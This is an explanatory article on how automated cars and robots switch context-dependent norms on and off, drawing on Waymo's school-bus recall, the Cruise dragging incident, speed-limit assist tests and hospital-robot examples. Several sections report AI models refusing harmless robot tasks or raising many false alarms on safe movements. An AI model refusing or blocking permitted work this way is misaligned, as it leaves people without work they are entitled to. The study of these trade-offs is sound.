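| September 22 | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of schedule |
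| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault. It said the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars drove past the buses.

The investigation began with a news report from Atlanta, also about September 22, which may describe the first event in Waymo's list. According to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025), the car approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The initial stop suggests that the norm came on and something else overrode it, since a car that had missed the norm entirely would have had no reason to stop.

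### Activation or priority

Waymo did not say outright that the cars were wrong about impeding a priority vehicle. But a school bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, so a car standing near it is not holding it up. The new software may have predicted that the bus was about to pull away. In some of these events, the cue may have been true because a city bus or an ambulance really was stuck behind the car, but Waymo gave no breakdown of the events.

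There is a good case for calling this an error of priority instead. A driver has to stay stopped for a school bus even when that holds up another bus, so software that moves to avoid impeding others has ranked the two norms badly, whether or not it is holding anyone up. Waymo's description of its remedy supports this reading, since the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus.

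The timing suggests that the ranking of norms is not the whole explanation. Waymo's cars already had features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, yet this behavior appeared only with the August release. Waymo attributed it to the new prediction method and mentioned no change in ranking. If the ranking was the same before August, any fault in it did no visible harm until the cars began to determine, while yielding to school buses, that they were in the way.

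The cars probably moved only because both faults were present. If the predictions had been accurate, the lower-ranked norm would seldom have conflicted with another norm at a school bus, and the right ranking would have kept the car in place despite the false judgment. Waymo's description of its update mentions a fix to the ranking but not to the false judgment. The update also contained unspecified "other enhancements" to behavior around school buses, which may have included better predictions.

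If the false judgment did remain, the new ranking has two weaknesses. First, it applies only to the setting for which Waymo wrote it. A car waiting for someone to cross the road might still determine that it is impeding a bus behind it, and the description of the remedy doesn't specify which norm takes priority there. Second, the ranking works only if the school-bus norm is on. If the car fails to detect the flashing lights, that norm stays off and can't outrank the norm of not impeding others.

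### After the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo expressed confidence that its fixes were sufficient when it announced the recall, and that it declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The regulator will also examine what caused these later incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus violations, and public schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while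 a student was crossing the street.

Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because a car can pass a school bus without getting a ticket. The period since March also includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run.

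NHTSA's comparison also has limits. Only about nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the update on November 17. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the date of its query, the count includes perhaps 35 school weeks after the update. In that case, even a remedy that cut weekly incidents by two thirds would leave more incidents after the update than before it. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate because NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Still, a fully effective remedy should have left no incidents of the kind it was meant to prevent.

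The later incidents may also have other causes. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). No ranking of norms would have prevented this. If NHTSA finds that other cars drove on because they again determined they were impeding someone, that would be strong evidence that the false judgment persisted after the fix.

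### The Cruise collision of October 2023

An earlier case had much worse consequences. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, ran cars in San Francisco until late 2023. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian along.

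Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month later, explains why. One part of the software detected collisions and chose the car's response. In many cases the right response was to pull over out of traffic, and in others the car should have stayed where it was. The choice depended on who else was involved, how severe the collision seemed and where the impact had occurred. On October 2 the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

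Pulling over was a sensible norm for many of the collisions Cruise had in mind, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But the car misclassified this collision as a side collision, which triggered that norm and kept the car from following the norm that did apply, which was to stay put. The error therefore produced both a spurious activation and a missed one, as often happens when a single label selects the whole response.

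Waymo's cars, by contrast, activated the right norm and then overrode it, so a better ranking of norms could keep them in place. As far as the filing shows, the Cruise car's software selected one response based on how it had classified the collision. Ranking "stay put" above "pull over" would have helped only if the software had compared the two. A separate check for people under or near the car before it moved might have prevented the dragging even with the collision misclassified.

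The fault was also hard to find by testing. Cruise needed about three weeks to search its driving records and run simulations. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By NHTSA's figures, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that mileage, such a collision would recur every 5 to 50 weeks.

Cruise stopped all driverless operations on October 26, 2023, and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2. Cruise never ran the update for long in public service. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

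### Robots that refuse harmless tasks

Household and factory robots can also activate safety norms spuriously, which usually makes them refuse a task or stop halfway. Most recent tests find missed activations more often. In *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), twelve AI models controlled a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as one where a cat is in the way of a microwave door the robot has to close. The models refused in 27.3% of episodes, caused harm in 37.4%, and mostly failed at the task in the rest.

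The same study included 12 harmless scenes, such as closing a microwave with nothing in the way. It reports how often each model completed these tasks but not how often it refused, so the completion rates give only an upper limit on refusals. Gemini 4 Argon refused 72.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 91.7% of the harmless ones, so it refused at most 8.3% of the harmless tasks. The limit is 13.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 25% for Claude Fable 5.2, which refused as many hazardous tasks as Gemini. The true refusal rates may be lower, because some of these failures were probably due to clumsiness.

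Those results look much better than the knife test results, in which most models flagged nearly every safe cut. This is probably because Chang and colleagues used harmless scenes with nothing at risk, whereas every safe cut involved a blade and a person beside the board. Models seem to handle plainly harmless tasks well but raise false alarms when a task merely resembles a dangerous one. A test that uses only plainly harmless tasks will therefore underestimate how often a robot refuses without good reason.

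Not every model makes this error, even when the scenes are chosen to provoke it. *GuardianBench* (2026) paired a safe instruction with an unsafe one in the same scene. Models mostly approved both, and on average they got both right in 24.1% of pairs. In Yeke, Temirel and Shreekumar's *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions it should have declined. That model is now old, and many of the instructions were impossible or ambiguous rather than forbidden.

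Models sometimes refuse because of a cue they describe as uncertain. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, told robots to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the only other thing on the table was a baby doll. In trials on a physical robot, the models refused 69 times before moving. In 35 of these refusals, they said the doll might be a real infant. In another 22, they cited what stabbing a doll represents. The 35 refusals count as spurious activations because the norm against stabbing infants does not apply to a doll. They were still sensible, because a model should not pick up the knife if it cannot rule out that the doll is a real baby.

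Researchers disagree about whether making a robot safer has to make it less useful. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a household test, IS-Bench, in which prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but reduced the share of tasks they completed. In *HazardArena* (2026), training a real robot arm to refuse cut dangerous completions from an average of 39.6% to 0.4%, while the success rate on matching safe tasks barely changed, going from 46.0% to 47.4%. Success rates on individual safe tasks changed more, rising from 37% to 55% for discarding a cigarette safely and falling from 42% to 35% for discarding ordinary items in the test about valuables.

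The HazardArena result probably makes the problem look easier than it is. As Chang and colleagues point out, its instructions named the hazard, so the arm could learn to refuse whenever certain words appeared, regardless of the scene. But the result shows that a robot can refuse more often without losing an equal amount of useful work when its training includes both safe and unsafe versions of a task. *HomeGuard* (2026) takes a related approach and has a model locate the relevant objects before it judges the risk. This safeguard matched commercial models at identifying risks and objected to safe tasks less often.

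Shan and colleagues trained a small add-on, Safe-Guard, on about 25,000 examples of safe and hazardous movements. It checks a predicted image of each movement's outcome and makes the robot back away if the risk is too high. In simulated trials of its training tasks, hazardous outcomes fell from 27.0% to 10.8% without loss of task success. It also allowed all 14 safe cuts in the knife test. On other tasks, it was much less accurate and only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra with extra information, so the narrow conditions it had learned did not transfer well.

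### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Designers often assume that a false alarm is a nuisance and a miss is a danger, so they prefer a robot that activates its norms too readily. Whether they are right depends on the norm. Let p be the probability that a norm applies, M the cost of missing it and S the cost of activating it spuriously. Activating the norm is the better bet when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × S, which means

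p > S / (S + M).

In the doll case, suppose that stabbing a real infant is 1,000 times as bad as refusing needlessly. The robot should then refuse if the chance of a real infant is above about 0.1%. For the Cruise car, pulling over needlessly was the worse error, because it could drag a person, while failing to pull over would usually just block a lane. If it was also 1,000 times as bad, the car should have pulled over only if the chance that this was the right response was above 99.9%.

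The number of false alarms matters as well as the consequences of each one. A third of the movements in the test by Shan and colleagues were hazardous, but the share would be far lower in ordinary work. The last column below applies each system's error rates from the test to an assumed share of one hazardous movement in 100.

| System | Hazards flagged | Safe movements flagged | False alarms per real one |
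|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 95% | 3% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71% | 25% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 28% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 33% | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 16% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 8.5% | 24 |

With most of the general-purpose models, a robot that stopped for each of these alarms would be close to useless, and its owner would be tempted to switch the alarms off. Claude Opus 5.5 raises fewer false alarms than the others but misses almost two thirds of the hazards. Shan and colleagues counted any risk estimate of 50% or more as an alarm, regardless of how serious a missed hazard or a false alarm would be. They found that, as a result, the models were better at ranking movements by risk than at deciding which ones to flag, so adjusting the threshold would help somewhat.

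The formula also treats each norm separately, which can make a spurious activation look less harmful than it is. On an empty street, a Waymo car that wrongly determines it is impeding a bus moves a few yards for no reason, and S is close to zero. Next to a school bus, the same mistake sends the car past children, so S has to include the harm of breaking the norm that the spurious one overrides. A threshold that is sensible on the empty street is then far too low, so the car should need much stronger evidence that it is in the way before it moves.

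## Stale activation: a norm outlasts its setting

A stale norm is hard to notice because the robot's behavior stays the same when the setting changes. A robot that starts chiming beside a sleeper draws attention at once, but one that stays quiet after returning to the corridor looks just as it did a minute earlier, when silence was correct. The robot can fail to detect the change of setting for several reasons, some of them deliberate design choices.

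### Norms that nothing switches off

The simplest cause is a norm with no deactivation condition. This condition is easy to omit because people usually think about when a norm should start. A nurse who tells the robot "keep quiet, he's just fallen asleep" wants it to keep quiet until he wakes. If the robot stores only "keep quiet", the norm stays active after he wakes.

Rechecking a norm's condition at every step, as Krishnamoorthy's system does, doesn't help if part of the condition is missing. If the robot stores the nurse's request without the part about the sleeping patient, the condition is empty and always holds, so the norm stays active after every check.

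A designer can give every spoken request a default expiry, such as two hours. If the patient sleeps for six hours, the robot will then miss the norm for the last four. If he wakes after 20 minutes, the norm will be stale for 100 minutes.

Robots controlled by large language models are especially prone to this problem. The model chooses each action by reading a running text of its instructions and what has happened so far. The nurse's request stays in that text after the robot moves to another ward, and nothing marks it as finished, so the model has to infer that it has lapsed. Software that summarizes the text to save space can make this harder. If the summary keeps "staff asked for quiet" but drops "while the patient sleeps", the text no longer shows that the request was temporary.

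Models follow a changed rule well when someone states the new one, as Kim and colleagues found with reversed New Year customs. On a ward, though, people rarely announce that an earlier request no longer applies. A designer could instead store each norm outside the running text with its own end condition, and give the model only the norms that are active. The robot would then depend on how well its other software detects that an end condition has been met.

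### Checks that come too late

A robot can have the right deactivation condition and still check it too rarely. Suppose the hospital robot checks its norms only when it passes through a doorway. If the patient wakes during the delivery, the quiet norm stays active until the robot leaves, and the robot may put down the medication without telling him what it is.

Checking the setting at fixed intervals limits how long a stale norm stays active. With a check every ten seconds, a norm can stay active for up to ten seconds too long, or five seconds on average if changes come at random moments. In those five seconds, a robot moving at one meter per second travels five meters.

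Some norms end without any visible event. When quiet hours end at seven in the morning, nothing in the corridor changes, so a robot that waits for a cue from its sensors will wait indefinitely. It needs a clock and a record of the hours to determine when the norm ends.

Cars have this difficulty with speed limits that apply only at certain times. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily tests in Queensland of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that does most of the driving while a human supervises. The researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at these limits, such as those in school zones. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school hours.

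If the car reached that zone in the evening, its error was spurious activation, because the limit did not apply when the car activated it. The error would have been stale activation if the car had entered just before school hours ended and kept to the limit afterwards. To avoid either error, the car would have needed to compare the hours on the sign with the current time.

### Missed exits

A robot can also miss the cue that a norm has ended. Exit cues are often weaker than entry cues, partly because people have more reason to mark the start of a rule than its end. *Qualitative assessment of Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA) systems* (Unger and Schubert, 2018) cites a study of road signs in seven European countries which found that signs were consistent where a speed limit began but less so where it ended.

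Other norms end when something disappears. A driver can move on once a school bus stops flashing its lights, and the hospital robot can make noise once nobody is asleep. But a camera may stop detecting a sleeper because he has left or because a nurse is standing in the way. A robot that always assumes the sleeper has left will drop norms too early, and one that waits for positive evidence, such as the patient sitting up, will keep some too long.

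Repeating the cue helps. Zheng recommends that road agencies post speed limits more often, so that a car that misreads one sign can correct itself at the next. Suppose a car notices 90% of signs and its misses are independent. If there is one sign at each change of limit, the car keeps following the old limit after one change in ten. If there is a second sign 300 meters further on, the car corrects most of these errors there and misses both signs at only one change in 100.

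### Out-of-date stored data

Some of a robot's information about its setting comes from stored data, which can be out of date even if every sensor works. A hospital might turn a bedroom into a storeroom while the robot's map still marks it as a patient's room. Or the robot may record at two o'clock that a patient is asleep and still rely on that record at four.

Fresh data would fix both errors, but only the second case is stale activation in the strict sense, because the quiet norm was correct when it activated. In the storeroom, the norm is wrong from the moment the robot enters, so the activation is spurious even though outdated information caused it.

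Digital road maps have the same weakness. According to Unger and Schubert, the speed limits in a map that a car cannot update online soon become obsolete. They also describe satellite positioning that places a car on the wrong stretch of road, which can produce the wrong limit even when the map is correct. For example, when a car leaves a motorway on a ramp running alongside it, the navigation software may still place the car on the motorway and keep applying the motorway limit.

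Cars can often correct a map by reading signs, but many roads have none. In 44% of the German accidents that Unger and Schubert analyzed, the speed limit depended on the kind of road and was not posted. A car on such a road has to rely on its map or recognize, for instance, that it has entered a town.

### Smoothing the setting detector

Designers sometimes deliberately make a robot slow to update its estimate of the setting. A detector that acts on every camera image can flicker between "corridor" and "patient's room" as people pass or doors open, and the robot's norms would flicker with it. To prevent this, designers use *smoothing*, in which the detector combines each new observation with its earlier estimate. Smoothing also makes the detector slower to react to real changes.

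Suppose the hospital robot is certain it is in the corridor, so its belief in "corridor" is 1. It then enters a patient's room, and each observation there multiplies that belief by 0.9. The robot changes its norms when the belief falls below one half.

| Observations made in the room | Belief in "corridor", multiplied by 0.9 | Belief in "corridor", multiplied by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
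| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The robot needs seven observations to switch from the chime norm to the quiet norm. If it makes one observation per second and moves at half a meter per second, it keeps chiming for three and a half meters into the room, possibly as far as the bed. During that time the chime norm is stale and the quiet norm is missed, even though every observation was correct.

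With a factor of 0.7, the robot needs only two observations. But two misleading observations in a row in the corridor, perhaps of a patient asleep on a trolley, also switch its norms, and the robot falls silent among people who need to hear it. If 5% of its observations in the corridor are misleading, independently of each other, and one correct observation restores its full belief, it would wrongly switch its norms about 70 times in eight hours there. With a factor of 0.9, a wrong switch would take seven misleading observations in a row, which would almost never occur.

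That comparison makes the slower detector look better than it is, because real misleading observations are rarely independent. A trolley parked in the corridor produces misleading observations for as long as the camera can see it, and seven observations take only seven seconds.

A designer can also leave the smoothing at 0.9 and give each norm its own threshold. Waking a patient may be worse than moving silently along a corridor, so the quiet norm could turn on as soon as the belief in "corridor" falls below 0.8, which takes three observations instead of seven. When the robot leaves the room, the norm turns off only once the belief in "corridor" climbs back to 0.8. That takes 16 observations if the belief in "patient's room" shrinks by the same factor of 0.9. The robot is then less likely to wake the patient, but it stays silent in the corridor for more than twice as long.

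People also carry behavior over from one situation to the next. In a *mode error*, someone acts as though a device were in a different mode, for example by typing a password with caps lock still on. Psychologists have found that people are slower and less accurate just after switching tasks, even when they expect the switch. A robot can load a new set of norms almost instantly, so most of its delay comes from detecting that the setting has changed.

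### How an error at the doorway becomes a lasting one

The errors described so far end once the robot has correct information about its setting. A robot that learns norms by watching people can turn a brief error into a lasting one, because it stores what it observes under its current estimate of the setting, even when that estimate is wrong.

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) simulated two agents moving from a library into a boardroom. As they moved, the agents learned which actions were permitted from people's yes-or-no judgments about photographs of both places. One agent always knew which setting it was in. The other was certain at the beginning and end of its route but unsure near the threshold, so it counted the judgments it received there toward both settings, to different degrees.

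For each norm, an agent stored an interval. The lower number, *belief*, is the amount of evidence that supports the norm. The upper number, *plausibility*, is 1 minus the evidence against the norm. The width of the interval represents how much the agent doesn't know. An agent with no evidence has an interval from 0 to 1, while an agent with plenty of evenly divided evidence might have one from 0.45 to 0.55.

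Each new observation moves both ends of the interval:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the observation

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and set how much the agent relies on what it has already learned and on the new observation, respectively. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which are made-up values, and the agent's interval for talking in the library runs from 0.30 to 0.60. The agent then receives a clear "yes", which counts as 1 in both formulas. The belief becomes 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 0.37 and the plausibility 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.64, so the interval moves up and narrows slightly.

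The agents ended with these intervals, among others:

| Permitted action | Share of people who said yes | Agent sure of its setting | Agent unsure at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
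| Drinking in the library | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

In all four rows that have a human figure, the sure agent's interval contains it and the unsure agent's interval misses it. Everyone approved of talking in the boardroom, and some of that approval ended up in the unsure agent's norm for the library. This is clearest in the last row, where neither agent had any data on drinking in the library. The sure agent's interval correctly stayed at 0 to 1, but the unsure agent's interval narrowed, which must have come from judgments about the boardroom.

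Mixing up the settings did less harm where their norms agreed. Nearly everyone approved of reading and listening in both places, and the unsure agent's intervals for those actions stayed above 0.7.

The unsure agent also had the narrower interval for talking in the library, 0.21 wide compared with 0.37, because it had counted extra observations from the threshold. A robot that treats a narrower interval as more reliable would trust the wrong estimate more. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that two agents could be said to agree if their intervals overlap. By that test, these two agree about talking in the library, although one interval's midpoint is below 0.5 and the other's is above it.

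These results come from single runs, and the researchers assigned each agent's certainty about its setting by hand. The simulation therefore shows how the error can arise, but not how often a robot with a real detector would make it or how severe it would be.

A further calculation with the made-up weights shows why such an error lasts. If the agent has a correct estimate of 0.42 for talking in the library, and then counts five boardroom "yes" judgments toward the library at full weight, its estimate rises to 0.66. Correcting it takes new observations in the library, which the agent doesn't get once it has moved on to the boardroom. Each one removes, on average, a tenth of the remaining error, so the agent needs about 15 to bring the estimate within 0.05 of the correct figure.

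Improving the detector will not correct a norm the robot has already learned wrongly. With a perfect detector, the robot would recognize the library and activate the mistaken permission to talk. To correct the norm without new observations, the robot would have to keep its old ones, record how sure it was of the setting each time, and relearn the norm from them. It could also ignore whatever it sees near a doorway, but it would then learn more slowly.

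### Speed limits in cars

Speed-limit displays in cars provide some of the best measurements of how well machines track changing norms. Since July 2024, new cars sold in the European Union have had to include *intelligent speed assistance* (ISA), which uses cameras, maps or both to determine the speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. Each stretch of road is a setting with its own limit. If the system fails to detect a change, it makes both a stale activation of the old limit and a missed activation of the new one.

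The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The system must also register a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, if the sign is undamaged and clearly visible. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 meters in two seconds, so the regulation allows the old limit to stay active briefly after it has stopped applying.

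Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, argues that measuring accuracy by distance hides errors that occur when the speed limit changes. Its testers drove three cars for about 4,500 miles in just over three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They recorded whether each car showed the right limit at every change. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that they ignored delays of up to two seconds.

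| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars showed the correct limit for over 90% of the distance, but the MG was wrong at about one change in four. The two measures differ because a car may show a wrong limit only briefly. If all stretches of road were equally long and every error began at a change, the MG would have shown the wrong limit for about a third of each affected stretch. The same figures could arise if it was wrong for the whole of some short stretches, as in towns where the limit changes often.

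A car can meet both distance requirements even if it updates the displayed speed limit late at every change in town. Suppose it drives 80 km outside towns without an error and 20 km in towns, where the limit changes 40 times. After each change, it displays the old limit for another 100 meters. It is wrong for 4 km in total, so it scores 96% overall and 80% in towns, which is enough to pass. The car should fail the two-second rule, but only where the signs are in good condition and the camera can see them.

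A count of changes is also incomplete, because a 100-meter error counts the same as a ten-kilometer one, even though the longer error gives the driver far more time to speed. A regulator that wants to limit staleness needs both measures.

### Missed signs, misread signs and old maps

Thatcham's percentages combine errors with different causes. Autocar describes the BMW's errors as limit changes that the system misidentified or missed. Only a missed change leaves the old limit active. A misread sign replaces the old limit with one that never applied, which is a spurious activation.

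*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars at times displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, such as 5, 15 or 100 mph. Some of these errors cannot have been stale, because a limit of 100 mph had not been correct on the previous stretch either. The cars may have misread ordinary signs, and the low figures could also have come from signs on private land beside the road.

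Poor map data caused some of the Tesla's errors. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the car struggled in the countryside, where its map data was worse, and that it also had trouble with LED signs. He did not say how many errors each problem caused. The map data may have been out of date, or it may have been wrong or incomplete from the start.

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, free until a car is seven years old. If a limit changes the day after an update, the map can be wrong for nearly a year. The European Commission therefore wants numerical signs to take precedence over any other information in the car. This rule protects drivers from old maps only when the camera reads the sign correctly, and a misread sign overrides a correct map.

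Al-Ani recommends that cars reject any reading that is not a legal limit in the country. This would stop a car from displaying 100 mph, and accelerating toward it if the display also controls the cruise control. It could also turn some spurious limits into stale ones. Suppose a car leaves a 30 mph zone, passes a sign for 60 and misreads it as 100. If the software only rejects the reading, the display stays at 30. It would be better for the car to check its map or indicate that the limit is unknown. The EU regulation already requires a question mark beside an assumed limit in certain cases where the system has no limit to show.

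Older studies found similar error rates. Unger and Schubert put the average at about 10% in good conditions and assumed 15% to 25% in rain or at night. Those figures come mostly from earlier technology and from tests that counted errors differently, so they can't be used to judge whether the systems have improved. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, may provide better data through its *On-road driving* tests. Until 2025, it checked speed-limit systems on a route of only 100 km. Autocar reports that the new tests will cover about 1,200 miles (1,900 km) in at least three countries.

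A car can also detect a new limit and still display the wrong one. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km in July 2026. In most of the 30 km/h stretches it tested around Brussels, the car exceeded the limit, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the car had recognized the 30 km/h signs, but often gave the limit as 50 km/h.

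The 50 may have been a stale limit from the road the car had just left. It may also have come from a map that the software ranked above the sign, or from a general assumption that the limit in towns is 50. The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and tested the system for only three days. Tesla did not comment on the findings, but it reported in a study published in September 2026 that cars using FSD match the speed of surrounding traffic. If the software prioritizes matching traffic, the car might have driven at 44 km/h even with the correct limit on its screen.

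## Rooms that are several settings at once

Indoors, several sets of norms often apply together. A patient's hospital room is a bedroom, a clinical workplace and a place for visits, sometimes all at once. A stretch of road, by contrast, has one speed limit at a time, so a car that shows the wrong limit has missed the only correct answer.

Suppose a hospital gives its delivery robot these norms:

| | Bedroom | Clinical workplace | Place for visits |
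|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | Knock, but not if the patient is asleep | Come in when medication is due | Knock and wait for a pause in the conversation |
| Noise | Stay silent while anyone sleeps | Stay audible so that staff know where the robot is | Don't talk over the visitors |
| Hygiene | Keep off the bed and the patient's belongings | Disinfect before and after each patient | Keep away from food that visitors bring |
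| Giving way to staff | Let the patient decide who comes near the bed | Clear the way for staff at once | Ask visitors to move only if staff need the space |
| Speaking of the patient's condition | To the patient alone | To the staff treating the patient | Only what the patient has agreed to share |

The table is made up, but nurses already follow several of these norms. *Nurses' Actions of Maintaining Patient Dignity* (Paala, Koskinen and Stolt, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of acute hospital care. Nurses in those studies knocked before entering, treated the area around the bed as private, and lowered their voices when they could not discuss a patient's condition in private.

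Patients mind some breaches much more than others. In *The perception of territory and personal space invasion among hospitalized patients*, Marin, Gasparino and Puggina (2018) had 300 patients in Brazil rate 33 situations from 1 to 7. Entering without knocking scored 4.75, and going through the patient's drawer without permission scored 5.07. A procedure on an intimate part of the body without a screen scored highest, at 6.17, while a similar question that didn't mention a missing screen scored 4.24. The sample was 93% women, most of them on a maternity ward. The printed scale runs from "totally unpleasant" at 1 to "extremely pleasant" at 7, but the researchers interpret high scores as invasion, which is the only sensible reading of the answers about the screen.

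### Why one label is not enough

Many setting detectors assign the possible settings probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose a room is a bedroom, a workplace and a place for visits at once, and the detector gives these settings 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A robot that loads only the norms of the most probable setting will apply the bedroom norms and miss the other two sets for as long as "bedroom" ranks first. A better camera might raise "bedroom" to 0.9, but the robot would still miss the other norms.

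The designer can instead have the detector score each setting separately, as a yes-or-no question, so the scores need not add up to one. Both methods can start from the odds that each setting applies, where odds of 9 mean the setting is nine times as likely to apply as not. The detector shares out one unit by dividing each setting's odds by the sum of the odds for all settings. It scores a setting separately by calculating odds / (1 + odds).

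| Odds for bedroom, workplace and visits | Shares of one unit | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 5.4 and 3.6 | 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78 |
| 1, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.50, 0.38 and 0.29 |

The robot has strong evidence for all three settings in the first row and little evidence for any in the second. The shares are identical, so a robot given only the shares cannot distinguish the two cases. With separate scores and a threshold of 0.7, it activates all three sets of norms in the first case and none in the second, where it should look again.

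An early hospital robot shows how a single label can work until a second setting appears. *Too Cool for School*, by Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, describes a planner for a robot that fetches a boy named Tom from his room when he has forgotten about class. If Tom's roommate is asleep, the variable SocialContext is set to "Silent", and the robot beeps and shows a message on its screen instead of speaking. The planner chose the right behavior in both trials, although an experimenter typed in the sensor readings.

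SocialContext has one value at a time, and the planner keeps conflicting values from overlapping. If a designer added the value "Visit", the variable could not represent Tom's grandmother sitting beside a sleeping roommate. The designer would need a second variable, the same remedy as separate scores. Tomic and colleagues already use one for whether Tom is skipping school.

### Blended or ambiguous

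A robot can reduce its uncertainty about an ambiguous setting by gathering more sensor data. Suppose a drawn curtain is equally likely to hide a sleeping patient or a medical examination, and the robot stops to listen for a few seconds. If voices are audible during 80% of examinations but near only 5% of sleeping patients, hearing them raises the probability of an examination to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. Hearing nothing raises the probability that the patient is asleep to 83%.

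A robot cannot resolve a blended setting by listening, because the room really is both a bedroom and a workplace. If it treats the room as ambiguous, it will keep gathering evidence for a choice it doesn't have to make, and the medication will be late. The opposite mistake is to treat the curtain as a blended setting and follow both sets of norms. The robot would then have to enter silently for the sleeper and also announce itself to the doctor.

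Separate scores alone do not prevent that second mistake. Behind the curtain, both settings score 0.5, but they would also score 0.5 if both applied half the time and neither applied otherwise. The scores don't show that one setting rules out the other. A designer can add that restriction as a rule, or have the detector estimate the probability of every combination of settings. Three settings have eight combinations, which is manageable, but ten have 1,024, and the robot will have seen few examples of most of them.

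### One room over a day

The robot's norms can change several times a day in a room where the furniture never moves. This table follows one patient's room:

| Norm | 2:00, patient asleep | 9:00, ward round | 15:00, family visit | 15:20, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no avoidable noise | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Knock and wait for an answer | Off | On | On | Off |
| Report the patient's condition aloud to staff | Off | On | Off | On |
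| Ask visitors to make room | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Clear the way for staff | On | On | On | On |

At two in the morning the room is mostly a bedroom, but a nurse may still come in to give a drug or turn on a light for the patient in the next bed. The robot therefore has to keep the norm of clearing the way active, and it would not have loaded that norm if it had labeled the room "bedroom".

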